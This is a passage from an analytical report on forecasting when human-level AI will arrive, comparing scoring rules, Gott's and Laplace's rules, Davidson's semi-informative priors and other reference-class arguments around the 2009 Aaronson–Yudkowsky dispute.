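| Brier score if AI arrives within 20 years | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Brier score after 20 quiet years | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 | 0.045 |

The narrower version of A gives arrival a probability about 2,200 times smaller than A does. If AI arrives, the two versions get nearly the same Brier score, because A's is already close to the maximum of 1, but the narrower version's log penalty is nearly three times as large. A's extra width adds only about 0.02 bits to the log penalty if AI doesn't arrive, and reduces it by 11 bits if it does.

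Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scoring for rare catastrophes for this reason, and their data include a similar case. In 1997 they asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave, on average, 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next twenty-five, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better, with an average log penalty of 0.09 against 0.21 (in natural-log units of about 1.4 bits each). The researchers then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' penalty rose to 3.21 and the others' to 2.63, which put the specialists behind by 0.58.

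Scores like these depend on how precisely forecasters can answer. The participants could choose only probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers about proliferation and borders were zero. On that scale, both versions of A would answer zero for the next twenty years. The log penalty is infinite when an event happens after a forecaster gave it zero, so the researchers counted each zero as 1%. In a dispute about very long timelines, this would discard the most important information, which is the difference between very small probabilities.

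### One arrival against twenty quiet years

The difference between two forecasters' log scores shows how strongly an outcome favours one over the other. A gave human-level AI a 1.48% chance of arriving within 20 years, and B gave it 21.3%. If it arrives in that time, B scores 3.9 bits higher than A, which favours B by about 14 to 1. A gave 98.5% to it not arriving, and B gave 78.7%. In that case A scores higher by about a third of a bit, which favours A by only 1.25 to 1.

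Twenty quiet years can't count for much against B, who also expected them, just less confidently. So A could be right for a whole generation and get almost no credit, even though this may look unfair.

An onlooker who starts with no preference between forecasters A and B should average their forecasts, which gives a probability of about 11% that arrival comes within 20 years. If it does, the onlooker's confidence in B should rise from 50% to 94%. The other 89% of the probability is on 20 years without an arrival, after which confidence in A should rise from 50% to 56%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two shifts balance exactly, so neither forecaster has an advantage in advance.

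Years without a singularity would take a very long time to support A as strongly as one early arrival would support B. The evidence would favour A by 3.4 to 1 after a hundred such years, and by 14 to 1 only after about three hundred. Even if A is right, then, its supporters will not live to see decisive evidence for it.

Most of A's forecast also can't be tested in practice, because 93% of its probability lies more than a century away. If another forecaster agreed with A about every year of the coming century but expected the wait after that to be a hundred times longer, no one now alive could tell which of them had the better forecast. Anyone testing A's forecast can therefore use only the 1.5% and 7% figures.

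### Width is not ignorance

A forecast can have a very wide range and still rest on excellent evidence, so the width of A's range doesn't show that A knows very little. For example, a single atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,730 years, a 10% chance of lasting less than 900 years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 19,000. Physicists have excellent evidence for this forecast. They can also check it quickly, because it gives each atom a 0.24% chance of decaying within 20 years, so about 2.4 million atoms in a sample of a billion should do so.

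Nobody can check A in this way, because human-level AI can arrive only once. A would need to get the width from somewhere else, such as a well-chosen set of similar cases.

A forecast can give a narrow range without any evidence to support it. If someone picks a year at random and predicts that AI will arrive within six months of it, the forecast is precise and easy to check, but it contains no information about AI. Even if it came true, that would be little evidence of a sound method, because a lucky guess gets the same score on a single question. Distinguishing the two by their scores requires many forecasts by the same person or method, as does measuring calibration.

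Even a well-calibrated forecaster may know little about particular cases. Tetlock and colleagues point out that someone who answers every question with the base rate can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen.

### Aaronson looks back

In December 2023, after people on Twitter had mocked the 2009 conversation, Aaronson wrote a long post about his mistake. Part of his defence was that hardly anyone had foreseen what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards. Most AI experts hadn't, and he knew their views from several AI courses he had taken between 1998 and 2003. Kurzweil had foreseen it, but he had also made many other confident predictions, some so precise that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. Aaronson added that he had changed his mind quickly when the evidence came, during the pandemic, and had taken a two-year position at OpenAI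 to work on AI safety. As early as 2014 he had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but had assumed that the experts had a good reason.

He concluded that he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. In 2023 he still thought it was true, in a sense, that no trend in 2009 led reliably to human-level AI by a particular date. But he had treated the lack of such a trend as evidence that nothing would happen. He compared this to how most of the world had treated COVID in early 2020.

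The example of A and B supports this diagnosis. A gives a 98.5% probability that AI won't arrive in the next twenty years. That is far more confident than anything B says about the same period, so it needs at least as much evidence. Someone who has no idea when AI will arrive can't justify being that sure it won't arrive soon.

The example gives less support to widening the distribution as a remedy, though Aaronson wrote that emotionally he wanted "to become even more radically uncertain". Suppose A keeps the median of 3,000 years but doubles the spread to two factors of ten. The chance of arrival within 20 years rises to 14%, but A must also give a 4% chance to arrival within the first year and a 14% chance to a wait of more than 450,000 years. Neither figure is sensible. If A made a mistake, it was in where the distribution was centred, and widening it doesn't correct that.

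In a reply to a reader, Aaronson came closer to a workable correction. He said he still had plenty of uncertainty in the exponent, and that his failure was mainly an omission. He said he should have acknowledged a strong possibility that, given Moore's law, much of the science-fiction vision would come true within a decade or two, and then thought through what that would mean. This amounts to giving B's view a substantial share of the probability, as in the mixtures above, while remaining unsure about the rest.

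Aaronson also blamed the way the question had been put to him. In 2009 he felt he had to either accept that a self-taught genius would soon build a world-destroying machine in a basement, or reject the whole way of thinking behind that prediction. If someone had asked instead whether a huge neural network trained on all the text on the internet might show an impressive grasp of language, he was confident he would have called it plausible, even in 1999. Belkin, the learning theorist, doubted that there had been any basis for this. Most researchers at the time argued against the possibility, and he compared them to a chemist in 1880 who dismissed turning lead into gold. The chemist's view was reasonable given the best knowledge of the day, although later physics proved it wrong. Aaronson replied that he would have thought only that the idea was worth trying.

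The 2009 forecast had not clearly failed by 2023, because Aaronson didn't claim that superhuman AI had arrived. But he told another reader that in 2009 he had thought it might plausibly take hundreds or thousands of years before any AI could do what GPT-4 (OpenAI's language model) and DALL-E (its image generator) were doing in 2023. It took at most fourteen. If A and B had applied their distributions to these abilities, A would have given arrival within fourteen years a 1.0% chance and B 13%. The outcome therefore favours B by about 14 to 1, as arrival within 20 years would. This is probably too harsh on A, who might well have expected such abilities long before human-level AI. Aaronson also called a long wait plausible, which is a weaker claim than making it the median.

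Several readers thought Aaronson was too hard on himself. One, Steve E, wrote, "You were wrong for the right reasons. Eliezer was right for the wrong reasons." Another, Alex K, rejected the lesson about change. He argued that although some things will change, any *particular* thing is much more likely to stay roughly the same than to change radically, so betting against a particular change is usually right. He had expected human-level AI to be decades away, not centuries, and believed that what happened had been unlikely given the evidence in 2009.

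A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast's probabilities were wrong. If A's probabilities are right, an event that A puts at 1.5% will still happen about once in 68 such forecasts, and people will then quote that forecast and forget the other 67. Someone who had independent reasons to find A's view 14 times as credible as B's would find the two views equally credible after an early arrival. The fact that many experts were surprised adds little evidence, because they were all surprised by the same event.

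Tetlock and colleagues distinguish forecasters who were wrong despite having sound reasons from those whose reasons were also bad. They write that history runs only once, so nobody can know whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller.

Whether Aaronson was unlucky or mistaken therefore depends on his reasons, which support only part of what he said. In 2009 it was reasonable to think that AI would probably not arrive soon, because the field had moved slowly and many experts expected no breakthrough. But he could not tell from the problem's apparent difficulty whether it would take three hundred years or three thousand, and a longer median leaves less probability for the near future. A commenter named Liron, who had shared the 2009 remarks on Twitter, made a similar distinction. He thought it would have been completely reasonable to give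 thousands of years more than a 10% chance, but that Aaronson's distribution put too much weight on the distant future. He estimated the penalty at "a few Bayes points", which fits the 3.9 bits by which A would score below B.

### Questions that nobody will live to see settled

Researchers have tried several ways of judging forecasts before the outcome is known, such as asking about earlier events. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other reverses the two figures. Since both give 18%, the outcome can't show which of them forecast better. But once they learn that the regime has survived, the first should move to 90% and the second to 20%. For AI, people could similarly state how likely each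 milestone is and how much reaching it would change their forecast.

Good milestones for AI are hard to find. Srednicki, the reader who held to Aaronson's old position in 2023, proposed that an AI should find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how prime numbers thin out, from elementary facts alone. Aaronson objected that only a handful of mathematicians in history could have done this. Removing every trace of the known proof from the AI's training text would also be difficult. Srednicki then suggested one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize problems, but conceded that nobody knows how hard those are.

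Even when a milestone is clear, people may disagree about what it means for the final goal. Aaronson asked whether the "dramatic collapse" of some AI timescales shouldn't greatly change the others. Srednicki agreed that the new systems were impressive but suspected that general intelligence needs a body closely coupled to a physical environment, in which case success with language is weak evidence of how close we are to it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, identifies the same difficulty in forecasting human extinction, where feedback is slow and there are only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

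Another test is whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly figures wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%. Tetlock and colleagues used each participant's five-year forecasts on proliferation and borders to calculate what their ten-year and twenty-five-year forecasts should have been at a constant risk. The participants' actual answers differed from these figures by 8 percentage points on average, and most of those whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more raised their later estimates too little.

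The same calculation works on the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, some of which run until 2097. The proliferation specialists' average of 5% for ten years implies 40% for a hundred years at a constant risk, and 40% is what they gave. The others' 13% for ten years implies 75%, but they gave 42%. They may have expected the danger to fade, or they may not have thought about how risk accumulates. (Disagreement within a group also pulls its average for the longer period down, so the mismatch doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent.)

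A check like this can reveal confusion, but it can't show which of two conflicting answers to change. A forecaster can also be consistent and still badly wrong. Both A and B pass because each took every figure from a single distribution.

Some researchers score forecasts against other forecasters' predictions instead of the outcome. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, each forecaster tries to predict what the others will say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to the method were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group.

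That is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary scoring when the forecasters know something useful, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. If Aaronson and Belkin remember the mood of their fields correctly, a panel of experts in 2009 could have accurately predicted one another's doubts about neural networks.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's final forecast, which is meant to draw on more information than the forecasts scored against it. Forecasters state their probabilities one at a time, and each can see all the earlier answers. After each answer, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them, measured by the log score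 each would expect if the final forecast were the true probability. The researchers prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest.

B would score better than A if the last forecaster gives human-level AI within 20 years a probability above about 8%, and worse if the probability is below that. The market could therefore reward one of them within a week, without anyone learning when human-level AI will arrive.

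The proof also assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, that their private evidence is independent given the outcome, and that they start from the same prior. People who argue about the singularity don't meet the last condition. Yudkowsky called the 2009 dispute "a battle of the priors", and evidence that would bring together two people with a common prior may leave A and B far apart. Srinivasan and colleagues report that earlier tests of such methods with real people had mixed results. A's 1.5% is a small probability at the edge of a distribution, and they warn that such probabilities may be hard to elicit when the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

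Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are optimistic about reciprocal scoring, but they allow that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. They argue that even such gains would be well worth having when the danger is human extinction. But gains limited to that range would do little to show whether a median of 50 years or one of 3,000 is closer to the truth.

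## Priors and base rates for an event that has never happened

In their 2009 conversation, Aaronson and Yudkowsky used the same prior but reached very different conclusions. Aaronson explained his estimate of a few thousand years by saying that "the prior just becomes logarithmic". A logarithmic prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten, so a wait of 100 to 1,000 years is as likely as a wait of 1,000 to 10,000. Yudkowsky thought this prior implied only another fifty or sixty years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for AI research.

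Each man's conclusion follows from a logarithmic prior if one adds a further assumption, and the two assumptions differ. (The derivations below are this report's own analysis, except where a source is named.)

### How one prior gives two answers

Let T be the total time from 1956 to human-level AI. A logarithmic prior gives T a probability density proportional to 1/T, so each factor of ten gets an equal share of probability. If T had no upper limit, those shares would add up to more than 100%. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and Aaronson told Yudkowsky that a uniform prior over all exponents "doesn't exist". To get a usable prior, a forecaster has to choose a longest possible time, M.

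By 2009, t₀ = 53 years had passed without success, which rules out every total below 53 years. The remaining probability lies evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 53 years and M:

P(T > t) = ln(M/t) / ln(M/t₀).

This equals one half when t = √(t₀ × M), which is therefore the median total time. If M is 100,000 years, the median is √(53 × 100,000), or about 2,300 years, close to what Aaronson said.

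| Longest time allowed (M) | Median total time from 1956 | Chance of arrival within 20 years of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 230 years | 11% |
| 10,000 years | 730 years | 6% |
| 100,000 years | 2,300 years | 4% |
| 1,000,000 years | 7,300 years | 3% |

Nobody has any evidence about M, yet it determines whether the median is two centuries or seven millennia. The chance of a singularity in the next twenty years depends much less on M. Raising M a thousandfold multiplies the median by 32 but divides the 20-year chance by only about three.

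A logarithmic prior over Aaronson's narrower range, a thousand to ten thousand years, has a median of about 3,200 years and needs no arbitrary limit in the distant future. But it gives no probability to anything sooner than a thousand years, so the long estimate now comes from the lower limit.

Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a different assumption, that 2009 was a random moment in the whole wait. If the wait lasts 10,000 years in total, it would be a surprise to find oneself in its first 53. The probability of being exactly that far along is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying this by the prior, also 1/T, gives 1/T², and the chance of waiting more than s further years becomes

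P(further wait > s) = t₀ / (t₀ + s).

The result is one half when s = t₀. In 2009 the median further wait was therefore 53 years, or until 2062, and the chance of waiting more than 3,000 years was 53/3,053, or 1.7%. T needs no upper limit, because 1/T² falls fast enough to keep the total probability finite.

The same formula comes from thinking about the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet. Suppose this rate, λ, is constant but unknown, and that all values of it were equally likely at the start. Fifty-three years without success make high rates improbable. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

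∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λs) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + s).

A prior that instead gives equal probability to each factor of ten in the hazard rate leads back to Aaronson's 1/T. A uniform prior on the rate is quite optimistic, although both priors sound like ways of admitting ignorance. The uniform prior makes a yearly chance between 1% and 2% as likely as one between 0% and 1%, even though every average wait of more than a century falls in the lower range.

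### Gott's random moment

The assumption of a random moment comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he reasoned that there was nothing special about the time of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence, when its remaining life would be between one-third and three times its age. Gott later wrote in *New Scientist* that he had told a friend the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later.

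Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*, where he preferred 95% intervals. At that level, something's remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For AI research in 2009, the interval runs from 1.4 to about 2,070 further years, so three thousand years lies outside it.

Gott also tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. In *Space Longevity*, he reported that his 95% formula had correctly bracketed the remaining time in office of 94.55% of them, with one case undecided.

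*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows why this success proves little. If someone picks many things in progress without regard to age, about half of them will be in the first half of their existence, whatever they are. This is trivially true, but it doesn't imply that any particular thing has an even chance of lasting to twice its present age. A sixty-year-old, for example, does not have a 50% chance of reaching 120. Once we know something's age, we should rule out total lifespans shorter than that and otherwise keep whatever we already believed about how long it would last.

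Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, challenged Gott to bet on this. In 1999 he collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall if his rule applied. He declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves calculated that he would have won every bet.

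This criticism applies to Yudkowsky's reply. Caves called the derivation that multiplies a 1/T prior by the random-moment factor "dead wrong". If a logarithmic prior describes how long AI was going to take, 53 years of failure only rule out durations shorter than that, as in the first derivation above. Gott's rule requires a prior of 1/T². A logarithmic prior can still produce the rule if it describes only projects that an observer finds under way. Long projects are overrepresented among those, because they offer more moments at which to find them, and correcting for this turns 1/T into 1/T². So Yudkowsky's fifty or sixty years do not follow from the prior Aaronson had named, unless Aaronson meant it to describe only projects found under way. Aaronson's thousands of years do follow, but only with an upper limit that he never gave.

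Caves still thought Gott's rule was the best available when one can't identify any time scale for the thing in question, as one can for dogs and people. AI research is somewhere between these cases. Nobody knows its natural lifetime, but most related time scales, such as a researcher's career or the length of a hardware trend, are decades. The only very long one Aaronson mentioned was the billion years of evolution, which nobody can convert into research time.

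There is another reason to doubt that 2009 was a random moment. As a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out, the number of people asking when AI will arrive is probably higher near the end of the wait. If that number keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. With a doubling time of ten years, the median wait for a random asker would be ten years. This would bring the date much closer, but it assumes that interest grows until AI arrives. Interest could instead grow during a wave of excitement and then collapse.

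### When to start counting

A much older rule gives almost the same answer as Gott's. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that all its possible values were equally likely before any observations. Under these assumptions, after n sunrises in n days, the probability of another sunrise the next day is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

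For AI, each year without success takes the place of a sunrise. After n such years, multiplying the yearly probabilities gives the chance of m more:

P(no AI in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n = 53 and m = 3,000, this is 54/3,054, or 1.8%, and the median further wait is 54 years. Gott's rule gave 1.7% and 53 years. The results differ only because this formula uses n + 1 where Gott's uses n.

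The starting date matters far more than the choice between these rules. Yudkowsky compared Aaronson's few thousand years with the time since Galileo, but he counted from Dartmouth for the logarithmic prior. The table applies Gott's rule to both starting dates and two others, assuming human-level AI has not arrived by 2026.

| Start of the clock | Median further wait, 2009 | Within 20 years, 2009 | Over 3,000 years, 2009 | Median further wait, 2026 | Within 20 years, 2026 | Over 3,000 years, 2026 |
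|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 53 years | 27% | 1.7% | 70 years | 22% | 2.3% |
| First digital computer, 1945 | 64 years | 24% | 2.1% | 81 years | 20% | 2.6% |
| Galileo's telescope, 1609 | 400 years | 5% | 12% | 417 years | 5% | 12% |
| Early societies, 5000 BC | 7,000 years | 0.3% | 70% | 7,000 years | 0.3% | 70% |

If we count from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, seventeen years without the event moved the median date from 2062 to 2096. For the median to be three thousand years away, we would have to start counting around 1000 BC.

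Someone could defend such an early start by saying that people have always tried to automate their work. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, considered this argument for a start in 5000 BC. Tom Davidson answered that technology changed far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. When he weighted each year by population, by economic growth or by technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 shrank to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years. Adding the 53 years up to 2009 gives a median further wait of roughly 190 to 270 years, so even counting from 5000 BC doesn't produce a median wait of thousands of years.

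The count of years without a thinking machine should start when failure to build one became informative. Nobody could have built one in 1650, so the lack of one then is very weak evidence of how hard it is to build one with a computer. This favours starting the count in 1945 or 1956 rather than in Galileo's time.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that it had not yet succeeded. He defined success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

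He began with Laplace's rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 years of failure up to 2020. He rejected this figure because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The results also depend on the length of a trial, meaning one attempt that might succeed. The chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

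To fix this, Davidson chose the chance of success in the first year by looking at other cases. If that chance is 1/N, then in his preferred version of the model the chance after n years without success is 1/(N + n). This is the same as Gott's rule with N − 1 extra years of failure added. Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2.

He took N from four reference classes, which are sets of cases similar enough to give a base rate. He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. The median of eleven successes took 75 years, but that list leaves out failures, so he used a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 for the first-year chance. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The other two classes gave upper limits. Technologies that transformed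 work and society have been very rare, which suggested less than 1 in 130. If scientists are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, a chance much above 1 in 100 for each would mean implausibly many successes every decade.

He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

With that figure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The median further wait from 2009 is 352 years, not far from the result of Gott's method when the count starts with Galileo. For 2026, the same formula gives a median wait of 369 years and a 5% chance of AGI within twenty years.

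Counting calendar years ignores how much work people do in each one. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Since the field had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, this doubled the estimate. In a third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so many trials would occur in a short time.

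| What counts as a trial | Low estimate, AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

In 2021, he estimated an overall 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These estimates included a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible.

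The estimate based on computing power depended on future spending. It was about 11% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 20% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson gave the two cases equal weight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the $100 million case was out of date within two years.

Davidson's model also shows how little Aaronson could infer from fifty years of failure alone. Someone who gave AI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in 1956, the field's first year, would have lowered that yearly chance only to 1 in 353 by 2009. Their median further wait would have grown from 299 years to 352, far short of 3,000. A median of 3,000 years in 2009 requires a first-year chance of about 1 in 2,950. Davidson thought anything below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify, so Aaronson's estimate only just meets that standard.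 Davidson concluded more generally that anyone who gives AGI a very low probability in the near future must have believed, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He deliberately left Aaronson's other evidence, the slow pace of the field, out of the model.

Aaronson pictures AI as a problem with "a million little keys", which a constant yearly chance of success may not fit well. Davidson tried a model in which AGI requires 100 separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and kept the same overall chance of success in the first hundred years. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because success in the early years becomes nearly impossible and the probability moves to later ones. A model of this kind gives a very low figure only if one also assumes that many of the achievements are still missing, or that even a century of work had almost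 no chance of being enough.

### Growth modes as a rival reference class

Hanson chose a different set of similar cases. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each period and grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. He wrote that this pattern weakly suggested a new period might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

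The estimate comes from counting doublings of the economy instead of years. Growth by a factor of 256 takes eight doublings. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 to 35 years, eight doublings take 120 to 280 years, and the industrial mode is already about two centuries old. On this view, the centuries of farming matter little because the economy grew so slowly that they add few doublings.

Hanson forecasts a new mode of economic growth rather than AI specifically. Machines that replace human workers are an obvious candidate for starting one, but something else could. The forecast rests on only two transitions between modes, which are too few to tell a regular pattern from a coincidence, and on estimates of prehistoric output that nobody can check closely.

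Davidson's third reference class, transformative technologies, draws on much the same history. He assumed two such developments, presumably farming and industry, and used them to argue that the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. A constant chance at that limit adds up to 54% over a century. Davidson used these events to limit how soon we should expect AGI, while Hanson used them to argue that a transformation could come fairly soon. The two results are compatible, and neither fits well with a median of several thousand years.

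### Spreading a prior over a very long future

In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether we are living at the most influential time in history, and thought we should start out very doubtful. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that ours is the one is one in a million. We would then need extraordinarily strong evidence to consider it probable.

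Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to this prior in a comment. He argued that when a range of possibilities extends indefinitely in one direction, the probability should decline along it instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. He added that some events that would make a century influential, such as extinction or the permanent adoption of one set of values, can happen only once, so later centuries are less likely to contain them even if the risk stays constant. MacAskill still argued from a very low prior in a later, longer version of the essay.

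Their disagreement matters here because a forecaster could spread the probability of AI's arrival over the future in the same way. The table compares three priors on the total time since 1956, each capped at 100,000 years, as of 2009.

| Prior | Median further wait | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each year | 50,000 years | 0.02% |
| Equal probability for each factor of ten | 2,250 years | 4% |
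| Proportional to 1/T², as in Gott's rule | 53 years | 27% |

A forecaster who gives every year equal probability, which might look like the most neutral choice, must be 99.98% sure that AI won't arrive in the next twenty years, just because the future could be long. MacAskill had a better reason to use equal probabilities, because he was asking which century is the most influential. Some century has to be, and before looking at any evidence it could be any of them. Human-level AI arrives when somebody first succeeds in building it. If people keep trying and each year brings some chance of success, early dates are more likely than late ones, as Ord argued. His objection to equal probabilities is therefore stronger for the arrival of AI than for MacAskill's question.

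### Objections to using such priors

Yudkowsky pointed out an absurd consequence of the rule he had applied. If AI took another fifty years to arrive, he said, someone using the rule two days beforehand would still expect to wait a hundred years.

Suppose AI arrives in 2062, 106 years after a 1956 start. Someone using Gott's rule would have given a median date of 1996 in 1976 and 2062 in 2009, and would give 2144 in 2050. On the eve of AI's arrival, the rule would give about a 1 in 19,000 chance of it arriving within the next two days. For any total wait, the median date is too early during the first half and too late during the second, so the rule isn't biased in one direction, but it gives no sign when AI is close. This would be a reasonable forecast for someone who knew only the starting date and that nobody had yet succeeded. Anyone who could visit the laboratories would have better evidence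 and would be mistaken to ignore it.

Aaronson raised a more general objection when he refused to use Bayesian reasoning (stating a prior and revising it as evidence comes in) outside domains he understood. We can easily list the possible dates of human-level AI (every future year, and never), but mathematics cannot show how to divide the probability among them. The last table supports his objection, because its three priors could each be taken to express ignorance, yet their medians range from 53 years to 50,000.

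But refusing to choose a prior doesn't make the next twenty years safe to ignore. Anyone who decides how much to prepare for AI is acting as though some probabilities are more reasonable than others. The logarithmic prior that Aaronson mentioned would have implied a 3% to 11% chance of AI in the twenty years after 2009, depending on M, which is hardly negligible for an event this important.

Yudkowsky and Aaronson had no way to settle their clash of priors, which Aaronson called "the fundamental problem for Bayesians". Yudkowsky thought rational people should be able to agree by exchanging information, but that most of what he and Aaronson knew was hard to put into words.

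A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, saw no sense in treating a "first trial" as a distinct event whose probability bears on all later trials, and judged the resulting prior "useless". Nothing in the history of AI does correspond to a first trial. Davidson can avoid part of the problem by setting a probability for a longer period, such as 10% for the first twenty years of research. It then makes no real difference whether he divides the twenty years into months or years. He still has to choose the 10%, and that choice depends on the reference classes.

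Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that some questions have no suitable reference class. Their subject is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not when AI will arrive. Insurers have data on many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which data they use. A country leaving the eurozone has fewer precedents, though one can compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor consider no precedent relevant to extinction caused by AI. There is also no theory from which to calculate its probability, as there is for asteroid impacts, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the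 lower quartile of the experienced forecasters' estimates was at least a hundred times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Even with log scoring, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. So a forecaster could exaggerate small risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. They argue that governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a number nobody can justify doesn't meet that obligation.

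*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) shows how much a prior depends on the choice of cases. Different ways of combining reference classes gave prior probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas Groff still thought the exercise useful, because it gave a reason for concern that didn't depend on speculation, while most of the classes did not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

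The objection has less force against forecasts of arrival, because scientists have often tried to build something new and some records show how long they took. Davidson's estimates of the first-year chance, from the lowest he finds defensible to the optimistic one, give a probability of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%. That is a factor of about 23, which is large but much smaller than 1,600. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are clear and matter in practice. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match humans before 2040, but only because the question defined this as performance in certain graduate exams. They thought that definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

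One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as they say it probably would. The same reply applies to dates, since a confident forecast of "not for centuries" has no better reference class than Davidson's 8%.

### Evidence that should change the prior

Evidence that is more likely if AI is near than if it is far off should raise the probability that AI is near, by an amount that depends on the ratio between those two likelihoods. Gott's rule, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, gives a 22% chance of human-level AI within twenty years of 2026. An observation five times as likely if AI will arrive in that time as if it won't raises the chance to 59%. Davidson's central first-year chance implies a 5% chance over the same period, which the same observation raises to 21%. A second, independent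 observation of the same strength would raise the two estimates to 88% and 58%.

Under Gott's rule, another year without a singularity lengthens the median wait by only one year and lowers the chance of a singularity within the next 20 years by about a quarter of a percentage point.

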